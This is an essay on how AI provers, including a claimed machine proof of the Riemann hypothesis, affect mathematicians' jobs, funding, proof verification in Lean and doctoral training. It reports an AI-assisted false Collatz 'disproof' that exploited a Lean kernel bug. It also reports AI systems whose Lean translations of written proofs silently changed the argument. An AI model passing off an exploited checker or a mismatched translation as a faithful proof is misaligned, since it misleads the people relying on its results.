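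Avigad fears losing a different group of customers, the people in science, business and government who now look to mathematics to understand what they are doing. If they find they can ask an AI system instead, he thinks mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy, and he calls this "the real sense in which we are in danger of being replaced". A physicist who once walked down the corridor to ask a colleague about an equation never paid for the answer, but such visits helped persuade the university that it needed the colleague.

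The jobs lost to this would be in teaching. *Hostages* lists engineers, physicists, economists, biologists and even accountants among the people mathematicians have trained. Avigad fears for the courses these students take. He says engineers will use AI to solve problems throughout their careers, so a course that forbids it isn't training engineers. He doesn't expect the demand to vanish overnight, but he thinks the loss would be hard to reverse.

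The evidence so far is thin on both sides. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoc at Harvard, who says that requests for tutoring and attendance at his office hours have fallen dramatically, but that is one person's experience, at a university whose students can get help anywhere. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) mention that the University of Chicago considered replacing large parts of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have gone ahead. On the other side, Etingof and Gerovitch observe that universities have kept teaching in person even though students have had excellent free textbooks and recorded lectures for years. They expect inertia to protect teaching posts for the foreseeable future. Inertia protects people in permanent posts more than it protects postdocs, because a department can shrink by not replacing people who retire.

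### If theorems were never the product

Many mathematicians respond to all this by saying that theorems were never what they produced. They usually cite William Thurston, whose brilliant theorems drove other mathematicians out of the field of foliations. In 2010, an undergraduate on MathOverflow asked what an ordinary person could contribute to a subject made by people like Gauss and Euler. Thurston replied, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because trying to prove it had led people to ideas that deepened their understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems the "residue" of the work.

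Bessis explains why a profession that believed this would still reward theorems. Almost nobody can judge a new concept when it appears, but everybody can see when a famous conjecture has been settled. Proving a hard conjecture usually required inventing a good idea, so the theorem was evidence of the idea and very hard to fake. Rewarding theorems also made it harder to give jobs to friends. Bessis owes his own reputation to a proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for a certain family of groups. He calls the part of himself that solved it a "social parasite" on the part that wrote the definition behind the proof.

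If Bessis is right, proofs that are easy to produce ruin the evidence universities used to decide whom to hire, rather than creating demand for mathematicians. Barak's account suggests that this is serious, because a university typically pays the salary and leaves it to other mathematicians to judge the work. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes the change coming sooner than Bessis or his readers expected. On the eve of a talk in Paris on 18 November, he asked his followers on X when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, and 40% of 763 voters said by the end of 2027. Alpöge announced his proof two days after the talk. Bessis regards the end of the old system as a disaster but also as a near-miracle, because it forces mathematicians to say what they value.

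Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (2026) borrows its title from Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. In a mathematical version of the library, every provable statement already has its proof on a shelf, so nobody needs to write one. Borges's librarians despair because nearly all the books are gibberish. A proof assistant could filter out the invalid proofs, but endless valid and pointless ones would remain, such as a separate volume for the sum of each pair of numbers. Only a visitor who knew what to look for and could read it would get anything from the library.

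So understanding would be scarce in such a library, but scarce things are expensive only if somebody wants them. Even if Thurston was completely right about what mathematics is for, a dean would still need a reason for the university to pay for it.

### Will anyone pay for understanding?

*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) is the most careful attempt to identify who would pay. The authors assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. Even if governments, companies and foundations stopped funding human research, Kontorovich expects that students would still pay. He argues that people who can think deeply have richer lives, and that abstract mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do so. He also argues that most people would rather learn from a person than a screen, citing how much children disliked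 lessons on Zoom during the pandemic. He thinks proofs that nobody reads are worthless, like thousands of machine-written novels without a reader, and asks who would pay for the electricity to produce them.

Koberda, who says he sometimes lies awake worrying about jobs for mathematicians, doubts several of these steps. If AI has already explored all of mathematics, students might choose another way to learn to think. He also fears that many universities could close their mathematics departments at about the same time, and that by the time anybody noticed the damage, too few people would be left to train new mathematicians.

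Kontorovich's argument is stronger than most because it relies on payments people already make. However, it covers only students who want deep mathematics. Much of the teaching that funds mathematics departments is calculus for students whose own departments require it and who would happily skip it. His argument makes it likely that some people will still work as professional mathematicians, but it gives much weaker support to his prediction that the world will want more of them than it does today.

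The humanities already depend on funding for human understanding for its own sake, and their record isn't encouraging. Morning Coffee's *What Is the Future of Mathematics?* (2026), a blog post by an amateur, predicts that universities will come to fund mathematics like the humanities. It quotes figures for American universities from 2011 to 2023, in which the federally funded share of research spending fell by 61% in the humanities and by 11% in science and engineering. A share can fall because other funding grew, so these figures don't measure job losses among historians. But they suggest that governments cut funding for understanding for its own sake before they cut funding for research that promises something useful.

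Barak argues that the funding of mathematics has changed many times and can change again. Archimedes advised King Hiero II, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medicis supported Galileo. Medieval universities mostly taught. States began to pay for pure research only from the 17th century, through royal academies and research universities, and even then Fermat worked as a lawyer and Newton ran the Royal Mint. Barak also expects education to matter as much as ever. The history is good evidence that mathematics would survive the loss of its present funding. But patrons supported only a handful of people, and American universities alone now employ nearly 20,000 mathematicians with doctorates.

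Like Tao, he cites chess, which he says is "actually thriving" despite the computers. He is right. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Sponsors and broadcasters pay because the result of a game between two people is uncertain, and engines help by showing viewers who is winning. Perhaps a few dozen players live well on prizes and appearance fees. Most other professionals coach, write, stream their games or sell courses, and their customers are amateurs who want to play better. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in 2022. Teams of a person and a computer never found the same audience. Kontorovich recalls that once engines were strong enough, a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the machine.

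In the 16th century, Italian mathematicians won posts by challenging each other to solve equations, and kept their formulas secret for the next contest. Such contests would be hard to make a living from now, because a modern theorem takes months or years to prove and few people could follow the proof. Explaining mathematics to amateurs is a more workable way to earn a living. Grant Sanderson does so through 3Blue1Brown, a video channel with millions of subscribers. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, imagines mathematicians as curators who select from a large body of AI mathematics and write books about it, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). But an advanced mathematics book rarely sells more than a few thousand copies.

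Avigad finds chess "small comfort", because schools don't make children play it for twelve years and few people can live on teaching it. His objection also shows that mathematics is much better off than chess, with a far larger paying public, because governments make everybody study it. Mathematicians would lose most of that advantage if governments and employers stopped believing that people need to know mathematics, and a thriving amateur scene wouldn't make up for the loss.

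Juhász considers mathematics a public good. Once a theorem is published, anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods, which is the standard argument for state funding. Juhász uses this idea to argue against colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain problems. He compares them to cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI but refuse because they value the slow process of discovery, which nobody would accept. If the mathematical problems matter to the public, banning AI does harm, and if they don't, the public may wonder why it pays for work on them. He adds that people might still value a proof found by a human, as they value handcrafted goods.

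His argument is hard to rebut as a case against a ban, but it doesn't help mathematicians keep their jobs. If the public good is the stock of theorems, a state should buy them from whoever supplies them most cheaply. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) extends this reasoning to a society that divides its mathematics budget according to who produces the most truth, whether that is a person, a computer or a plank of wood. The essay rejects the premise because it defines mathematics as something people do, like dancing, but it concedes that doing mathematics as a profession could become virtually impossible.

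The public-good argument supports mathematicians only if the good is a population of people who understand mathematics. A country might reasonably want some citizens who can tell whether an AI system's reasoning about a bridge or a currency makes sense, and no company has much incentive to train them for everybody else's benefit. Koberda calls this "epistemic self-governance". The argument may well persuade governments, but it justifies only as many mathematicians as a country thinks it needs for safety, and that number has no reason to rise when proofs become easier to produce. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that some funding doesn't depend on persuading anyone, because donors endowed posts specifically for academic mathematics and universities generally can't use them for anything else.

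## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to judge?

People who pay for mathematics are paying partly for an expert's word that a result is right. Accountants sell something similar. Spreadsheets let their clients do the sums themselves, but a spreadsheet applies whatever formula it holds to whatever numbers someone typed in, so clients still needed a person who could tell whether the answer made sense.

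### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has reviewed audits of spreadsheets that organizations were using. The 2008 version of his review, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, covers 113 spreadsheets audited from 1995 on, 88% of which contained errors. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only errors that changed a result by at least 5%, and still found them in 21 of 23 spreadsheets.

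People get a few percent of spreadsheet formulas wrong, and programmers make errors at a similar rate. Even a low error rate can make a total unreliable, because each total depends on many cells. If 2% of cells are wrong and the errors are independent, a total that depends on 50 cells has only a 36% chance of being right. Checking catches only some of the errors. When Panko asked students to find errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, those working alone found 63% and groups of three found 83%.

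The best-known case is *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 20 rich countries after 1945. They reported that when public debt passed 90% of GDP, the economy shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the figure to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce it and asked for the spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected figure of 2.2% growth.

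The formula error accounted for only 0.3 points of that 2.3-point difference. Most of the rest came from choices about which years to include and how to weight countries. New Zealand entered the average through a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. Excel ran both calculations as entered, and Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the weighting.

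### What Lean checks

Excel couldn't have caught the missing rows, because nothing in the file recorded which countries the average was supposed to cover. In a formal proof, the theorem statement records what is supposed to be proved, and Lean checks the proof against it.

Lean is large and complicated, but its users don't have to trust most of it. The one-word proof `ring`, for example, calls a procedure that writes out a long chain of elementary steps, such as replacing ba with ab. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows by one of a fixed list of logical rules. If a bug in `ring` produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the chain. The kernel checks the output of an AI prover in the same way, so bad attempts do no harm as long as the kernel works.

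A proof checker can accept a false proof. The Collatz conjecture says that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd, one always reaches 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI help. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, the code exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Three days later somebody reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. The developers had a fix an hour after that report. The false disproof had also passed an outdated copy of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug.

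Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A formal proof shows that con-leche accepts no contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory contains none. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. A false proof would now have to get past several such programs, a protection that spreadsheet users have never had.

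### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Buzzard's blog Xena gives a natural-looking way of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and it is wrong. Lean accepts the following proof that the statement is false:

```
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ start at 0. The proof supposes that the statement holds and applies it to a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. But 0³ + 0³ does equal 0³, a contradiction. Every step is valid, but the theorem doesn't bear on Fermat's claim, which was about positive numbers. Klowden and Tao use the same mistake to explain why formalization can't remove the need for people to read what a machine has proved.

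A Lean user would spot this mistake in seconds. Others are harder to see because Lean has conventions that mathematicians don't use. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. A statement that uses subtraction or division can therefore be true for a reason its author never intended.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Buzzard says that stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. Axiom Math's theorem about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and as of November Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's proof had succeeded.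 This is decent evidence, because a list of groups with a mistake in it would probably be impossible to prove complete, but it wouldn't reveal a definition so weak that the theorem became easy.

A related problem arises when somebody uses Lean to vouch for a written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give examples of AI systems that changed the argument of a written proof while translating it into Lean code. One is OpenAI's work on the fluid equations, where they found that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also show that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers the worst imaginable texts, so we can't conclude much from it about a typical paper. Their examples are more troubling because, although the theorem is true however the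 code proves it if the formal statement is right, a reader who studies the 166 written pages to learn why may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis says that all of those other points lie on one line, where the real part of the number is ½. If so, explains Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians get the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given size and the predicted number. In Mathlib the statement is short:

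```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The formula uses n + 1 because n starts at 0, the convention that caused the error in the version of Fermat's theorem above. The formula excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one anyway.

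On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted his four-page note and the Lean archive, which has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, shows that two of those files contain the whole claim and the rest contain the proof. So people had to judge only the statement, and number theorists had vetted Mathlib's version of it long before.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct after it had passed four tests that Buzzard had proposed the week before. Experts had approved the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in the archive matched the one in Mathlib word for word. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof.

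J. L. Nielsen argued in a manuscript dated the day of the release that the proof was invalid because some of its intermediate definitions were true of everything. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection by rebuilding the archive and tracing its dependencies. The objection fails because such definitions can't make a kernel-checked theorem false, even if they are useless or badly named, and the final theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

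Earlier proofs of this size had taken far longer to certify. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, with about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the greengrocer's pyramid. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that after years of work the journal's referees were only 99% certain of it. Hales began a formal proof to settle the matter and finished in 2014. The formal proof took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

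### What people gain from a proof they can't read

People can use a machine-checked theorem without reading its proof. For a century, number theorists have proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee the answer only if a generalized form of the hypothesis held. Alpöge's archive proves the generalized form too, so Miller's test now comes with a guarantee. The practical change is small, because programmers had relied on similar tests for decades and a slower test with a full guarantee has existed since 2002.

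The proof also adds little confidence because, as Pagel notes, almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false, and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. Mathematicians had hoped a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard a few days after the release: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge's note describes the starting idea, which was to transfer a method of Sergei Stepanov's to the ordinary whole numbers. In 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. He built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree allows, so this limits the number of solutions. Alpöge didn't publish the full argument in words because, by his own account, he hadn't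 mastered the mathematics around it and didn't want to post something huge and unreadable.

He first estimated that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that a joke and estimated about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had deliberately let the proof run long, and said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

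He was right about that. Fukui reports that a rewrite appeared on 25 November and proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would finish the rewrite in about four days and the original in roughly 600. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) compares three versions of the code to see how much of the original survives. It quotes the notes that came with one version, whose author worked with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude.

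Written accounts followed within days. Fukui lists a 265-page guide to the basic case, which assumes thirteen of the facts it needs, and a commentary on the short version that AI agents wrote and no human has refereed. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proves its assertions in ordinary mathematical language, citing the literature for known results. Its argument limits, from one side, the error in a weighted count of certain primes. A zero off the line would break that limit, so the argument doesn't need to locate the zeros directly. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

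Within a week or two, the proof was no longer too long to read. Mathematicians may also come to see why the theorem is true, but that could take years. Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof", the one textbooks end up using, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that finding the right one may be the most valuable part of the work.

### Is a correct proof worth anything by itself?

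The philosopher Weatherall and the mathematician Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They call a proof correct if somebody could turn it into a formal one, and they define its value as whatever lets it serve its purpose in mathematical practice.

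Klowden and Tao argue that a correct proof can still interest nobody, because its result is trivial or concerns objects with no connection to the rest of mathematics. They say a proof should also show why its conclusion holds by deriving it from things the reader already understands. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer check too long to do by hand. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result, and that people simply wanted to understand it. Experienced mathematicians can usually smell whether an argument is promising before they check it, but a proof that a machine has optimized only for correctness may be what Klowden and Tao call "odorless".

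Weatherall and Wolfson also make the stranger claim that correctness isn't necessary. They doubt that any accepted proof is impossible to formalize, since logicians could always invent a system to fit it, but they argue that no single system can set the standard. Kurt Gödel showed that a system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that arithmetic is consistent has to come from outside it, and mathematicians value such proofs anyway. Weatherall and Wolfson add that flawed arguments can be very valuable. Henri Poincaré won a prize from the king of Sweden in 1889 for a paper on the motion of three bodies under gravity, then found a serious mistake in it. While repairing the argument, he discovered the behaviour now called chaos.

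Weatherall and Wolfson concede that the Poincaré case supports the claim only if a failed proof counts as a proof. Their first claim, that a proof no human can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are doing, is the one that matters for provers. It is convincing about most of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, but less so about the Riemann hypothesis. Theorems that depended on the hypothesis are part of what mathematicians do, and the archive settled them overnight. It may be better to say that the archive contributed a fact of some value, but that mathematicians still have to find the explanation.

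Braverman starts from the same gap. As long as proofs were hard, mathematicians could judge whether a result mattered by whether it solved a famous problem. Now that machines can solve such problems too, mathematicians have to decide openly what they value, and he thinks they should stop being embarrassed about "moving the goalposts". He argues that a machine can't settle what matters to us, any more than a better cook can settle what somebody else enjoys eating, though he doesn't claim that people will always ask better questions than machines. He also thinks that a community can do this job credibly only if plenty of its members, not just a small committee, are still doing mathematics.

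### Can AI judge as well?

One objection is that explaining, choosing and judging are also skills, and AI systems are acquiring them. There is already evidence of this for explanation. Within five days of the Riemann announcement, AI had helped to make the proof far shorter, and AI agents were writing the commentary. Braverman's example of the cook is also open to question. Nobody can decide for another person what they enjoy, but a restaurant that predicts it well can order for them.

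The best direct test of judgment comes from AI safety research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of research proposals and asked models which of each pair experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. If the model judged each pair once, it got about 55 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26. Since this was the best of several models, some of its lead over chance may be luck.

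In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Her *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two of them scored at about chance and one scored below it. That same autumn, AI provers solved problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in proving theorems evidently doesn't bring progress in this kind of judgment, perhaps because models get a clear training signal from proofs but not from good research proposals.

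The test used only 92 pairs, and they were safety proposals rather than mathematics. The experts' preferences may also be poor predictors of which projects succeed. Mathematics may be easier to learn from, since two centuries of journals record which definitions other people took up. Models have done better at finding faults in papers, another part of a referee's job. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford compared GPT-4's comments on papers with those of human reviewers. For papers from the *Nature* journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points matched a reviewer's, compared with about 29% between two human reviewers. GPT-4 is now an old model, so models seem to have learned to find faults much earlier than to judge which of two ideas deserves a year's work.

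Human judgment has held up here for now, but it is the least secure of the things mathematicians could rely on, because the evidence for it is a gap of 17 percentage points in one small test. Braverman's argument would hold even if a model scored 100%, because it concerns who has the right to decide. That also makes it a weaker argument about jobs, since a person can exercise that right by accepting a recommendation.

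### Whose word is still needed?

Checkability seems at first to strengthen the comparison with the spreadsheet. Firms took the risk of handing arithmetic to Excel because the savings were so large, and Panko's audits found errors in most of the files examined. Handing a proof to a machine and checking it in Lean is far safer. If accountants could prosper despite spreadsheet errors, mathematicians ought to do well with a tool that is almost never wrong.

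But the errors were part of the reason firms needed accountants. Somebody had to notice that five countries were missing and object to the weighting of New Zealand. Proof checkers eliminate almost all of the first kind of work. Experts also lose a privilege that came with it, since outsiders no longer need them to say whether a proof is valid.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had solved an old open problem by proving that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer reasonably declined to look for the mistake, since such papers nearly always contain one, and suggested that he formalize the argument. Fukui had never used Lean, but AI agents did most of the typing. He learned, without taking a week of a mathematician's time, that his last step rested on a claim the manuscript hadn't proved.

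Judgment moves to the formal statement, as Fukui says, but that doesn't create much work. A definition in Mathlib needs careful vetting only once, and then every later proof can use it, whereas somebody has to decide every month whether the new invoices in a spreadsheet are real. Number theorists approved the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody had a proof, and the same statement would have served for ten proofs. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* reported in March that only a handful of people maintained Mathlib full time, although it held more than 120,000 definitions. New fields will need new definitions, and AI-written libraries such as the one behind Axiom's theorem need more human readers than they have. Even so, this is perhaps enough work for hundreds of people, but not for a profession.

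I therefore think checkability weakens the spreadsheet comparison as a forecast about jobs, even though it makes delegation safer. Applied mathematics is different. Lean can confirm that a bridge stands up according to a set of equations, or that a program meets its specification, but it can't check whether the equations describe the bridge or the specification describes what the customer wanted. Each project requires new judgments of this kind, as in accounting, and an engineer may make them rather than a mathematician.

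## What has happened so far to mathematicians' jobs, training and credit?

Hardly any employment figures yet cover the months in which AI began to solve famous problems. The American Mathematical Society surveys US departments about new doctorates and hiring, but its reports come out well after the year they describe. NCSES's figures on where new graduates were going end with those who finished in 2024.

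Universities also hire once a year, advertising in autumn, interviewing in winter and making most offers by spring. The 2025–26 season was therefore almost over when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told a panel in November that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years, according to Chu's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026). The current season is the first in which hiring committees know about these changes, and nobody will be able to count its appointments before mid-2027.

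### Jobs and career plans

Cuts to graduate programs, not AI, caused the clearest loss so far. In June the number theorist Michael Harris wrote in Boston Review that the cuts had cost American universities 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year. These universities award about 2,000 mathematics doctorates a year, and some students never finish, so 200 places is probably a little under a tenth of a year's intake. Departments choose new students over the winter, before the year's first big AI result.

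*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants, affecting about 3,800 projects. In the paper's survey of 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs shortly afterwards, barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. Young scientists can evidently lose confidence in an academic career within months for reasons other than AI.

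Young mathematicians have also lost confidence in academic careers, and they blame AI. Three doctoral students at MIT wrote a questionnaire for their department, hoping to send the faculty a letter about AI. It spread much further, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% said more likely. AI would make tenure-track jobs harder to get, according to 76% of respondents, while 7% expected it to make them easier to get.

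The respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a survey today might look worse. But they were volunteers, and worried people are more likely to fill in such a form. The main question also records only the direction of a change, so a student whose estimate of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose estimate fell to 10%. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) has more telling figures, with 81% having considered changing their plans because of AI but only 8% having decided to. Funding cuts probably don't explain these answers, since the cuts began well over a year before July.

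If many of these people leave, universities may still employ as many mathematicians as before, because academic posts usually attract far more applicants than a department can hire. The departures would at first change who fills the posts. The number of mathematicians employed would fall only if departments ran short of good candidates or stopped advertising posts.

The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes the best-known departure so far, that of Jacob Tsimerman, who announced at his Fields Medal ceremony that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Ernest Ryu of UCLA had gone to OpenAI too. Neither move means that employers want fewer mathematicians, since a company is paying for their skills and a professor who leaves may free a post for someone else. Tsimerman's expectation that AI will become "robustly superhuman" at research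 mathematics is a worse sign for the profession. In August he helped organize a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI to discuss what that would leave for people to do.

Some mathematicians had begun moving to companies earlier and less visibly, partly because of their field's own hiring rules. Avigad describes young researchers who learned to build formal libraries or train neural networks but could often publish the results only in computer science. Those publications "count for nothing" when they apply for jobs in mathematics, so many left doctoral programs and postdocs for technology companies. He says they earn good money and do interesting work, but many miss mathematics.

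Companies also hire mathematicians by the hour. In January the firm Handshake AI offered professors in Harris's department $185 to $400 an hour, or $1,850 to $4,000 for a ten-hour week, to help train a model to read and summarize research papers. The offer ran only to the end of February, with a likely extension, so it was closer to a consulting job than to a career. The work might also make these experts harder to employ, because it teaches the model one of their skills.

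### Problems for beginners

A doctoral student's first research problem is often a modest extension of an existing theorem. An adviser might ask whether a result about one family of equations also holds for a slightly larger family. The method already exists, a beginner can finish in a year or so, and no expert has bothered to work it out. AI provers are very good at such problems because they can draw on the literature and adapt known arguments. A student who gives the problem to a prover can get the theorem without developing the understanding and independence that the exercise is meant to build. This is the main worry about doctoral training in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

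Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026), a blog post on theoretical computer science, recalls new students asking how they could compete with stars such as Richard Karp or Avi Wigderson. Advisers used to reply that even Karp has limited time, so a student could take a problem he wasn't working on or think about one for longer. New students now ask the same question about Claude and ChatGPT, but the old answer no longer works because these systems can work on thousands of problems at once. According to *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), students can't rely on knowing more than the AI either.

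Supervised exams catch most copied homework, while a thesis was protected by having to contain something new. A student could hardly have copied the proof of a theorem nobody had proved before, so novelty was good evidence that the student could do research. An AI prover removes that protection because it can produce a new theorem as easily as an old one.

Tao wants the profession to re-examine teaching, mentoring and hiring, and he would restrict AI "quite tightly" in the training of young mathematicians because correct homework was never the goal. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the doctorate. It describes the degree's purpose as training people who can reason without delegating every difficulty, decide what to delegate and judge the results, with new theorems as a by-product.

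Etingof and Gerovitch conclude that a thesis need not contain the first proof of a result. The student could instead contribute a method, a question or a connection between known results, and examiners would rely more on talks and oral exams. They also propose small research groups in which students first discuss a problem among themselves and take notes. The professor then gives the notes to an AI system, the students divide up its reply and check it, and everybody revises a shared document. This makes students think about the problem before they see the AI's reply, and each must understand part of that reply well enough to explain it to the others.

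Others want to change what students learn before the thesis. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) would put more weight on posing problems, explaining ideas and finding faults in arguments, and they think students should have a say. Avigad would require every doctoral student to learn basic use of AI and formal tools, alongside algebra and topology. Departments are only beginning to decide. Harvard's CMSA held a closed workshop on doctoral training in September, the *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* (2026). In November, *Hostages* still included the question of what a thesis and its defense will look like.

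Junior accountants face a milder version of the same problem. AI is taking over the data entry that taught them to spot wrong figures, but the route into the profession still exists. To become a certified public accountant in the United States, a candidate has to pass a national exam and usually work for at least a year under a licensed accountant. The exam doesn't test everything candidates would have learned from data entry, but it forces them to learn the subject without AI. Firms that want licensed accountants later also have to employ some beginners now.

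Mathematics has no equivalent of the in-person exam that accountants take at the end of their training. American doctoral students take qualifying exams, but these cover established material and come before the research. The thesis both trains people to do research and certifies that they can, so AI weakens both functions. A department could copy the accountants by examining candidates in person at the end, which is roughly what Etingof and Gerovitch recommend. This would be voluntary, whereas the law requires accountants to qualify.

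The tools are too new for any long-term study of doctoral students in mathematics. The nearest evidence comes from schools and hospitals. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either ordinary access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or no AI. Students with ordinary access did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, when no one had AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. This suggests that how students use a model matters a good deal, although algebra exercises are very different from research.

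Experienced people may lose skills too. Researchers in Poland studied doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and whose clinics introduced an AI system for spotting precancerous growths. Before the clinics adopted the system, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in about 22%. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes in the clinics may have contributed.

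Skills can also grow. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, notes that top chess players have learned from the style of programs whose moves they often found incomprehensible. Mathematicians have had some similar success. In August an OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who soon published a simpler argument that went further. But Kun, Thom and the chess players were already experts, and a student who hasn't yet learned to struggle with a proof may learn much less from reading a machine's.

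### Papers as evidence of ability

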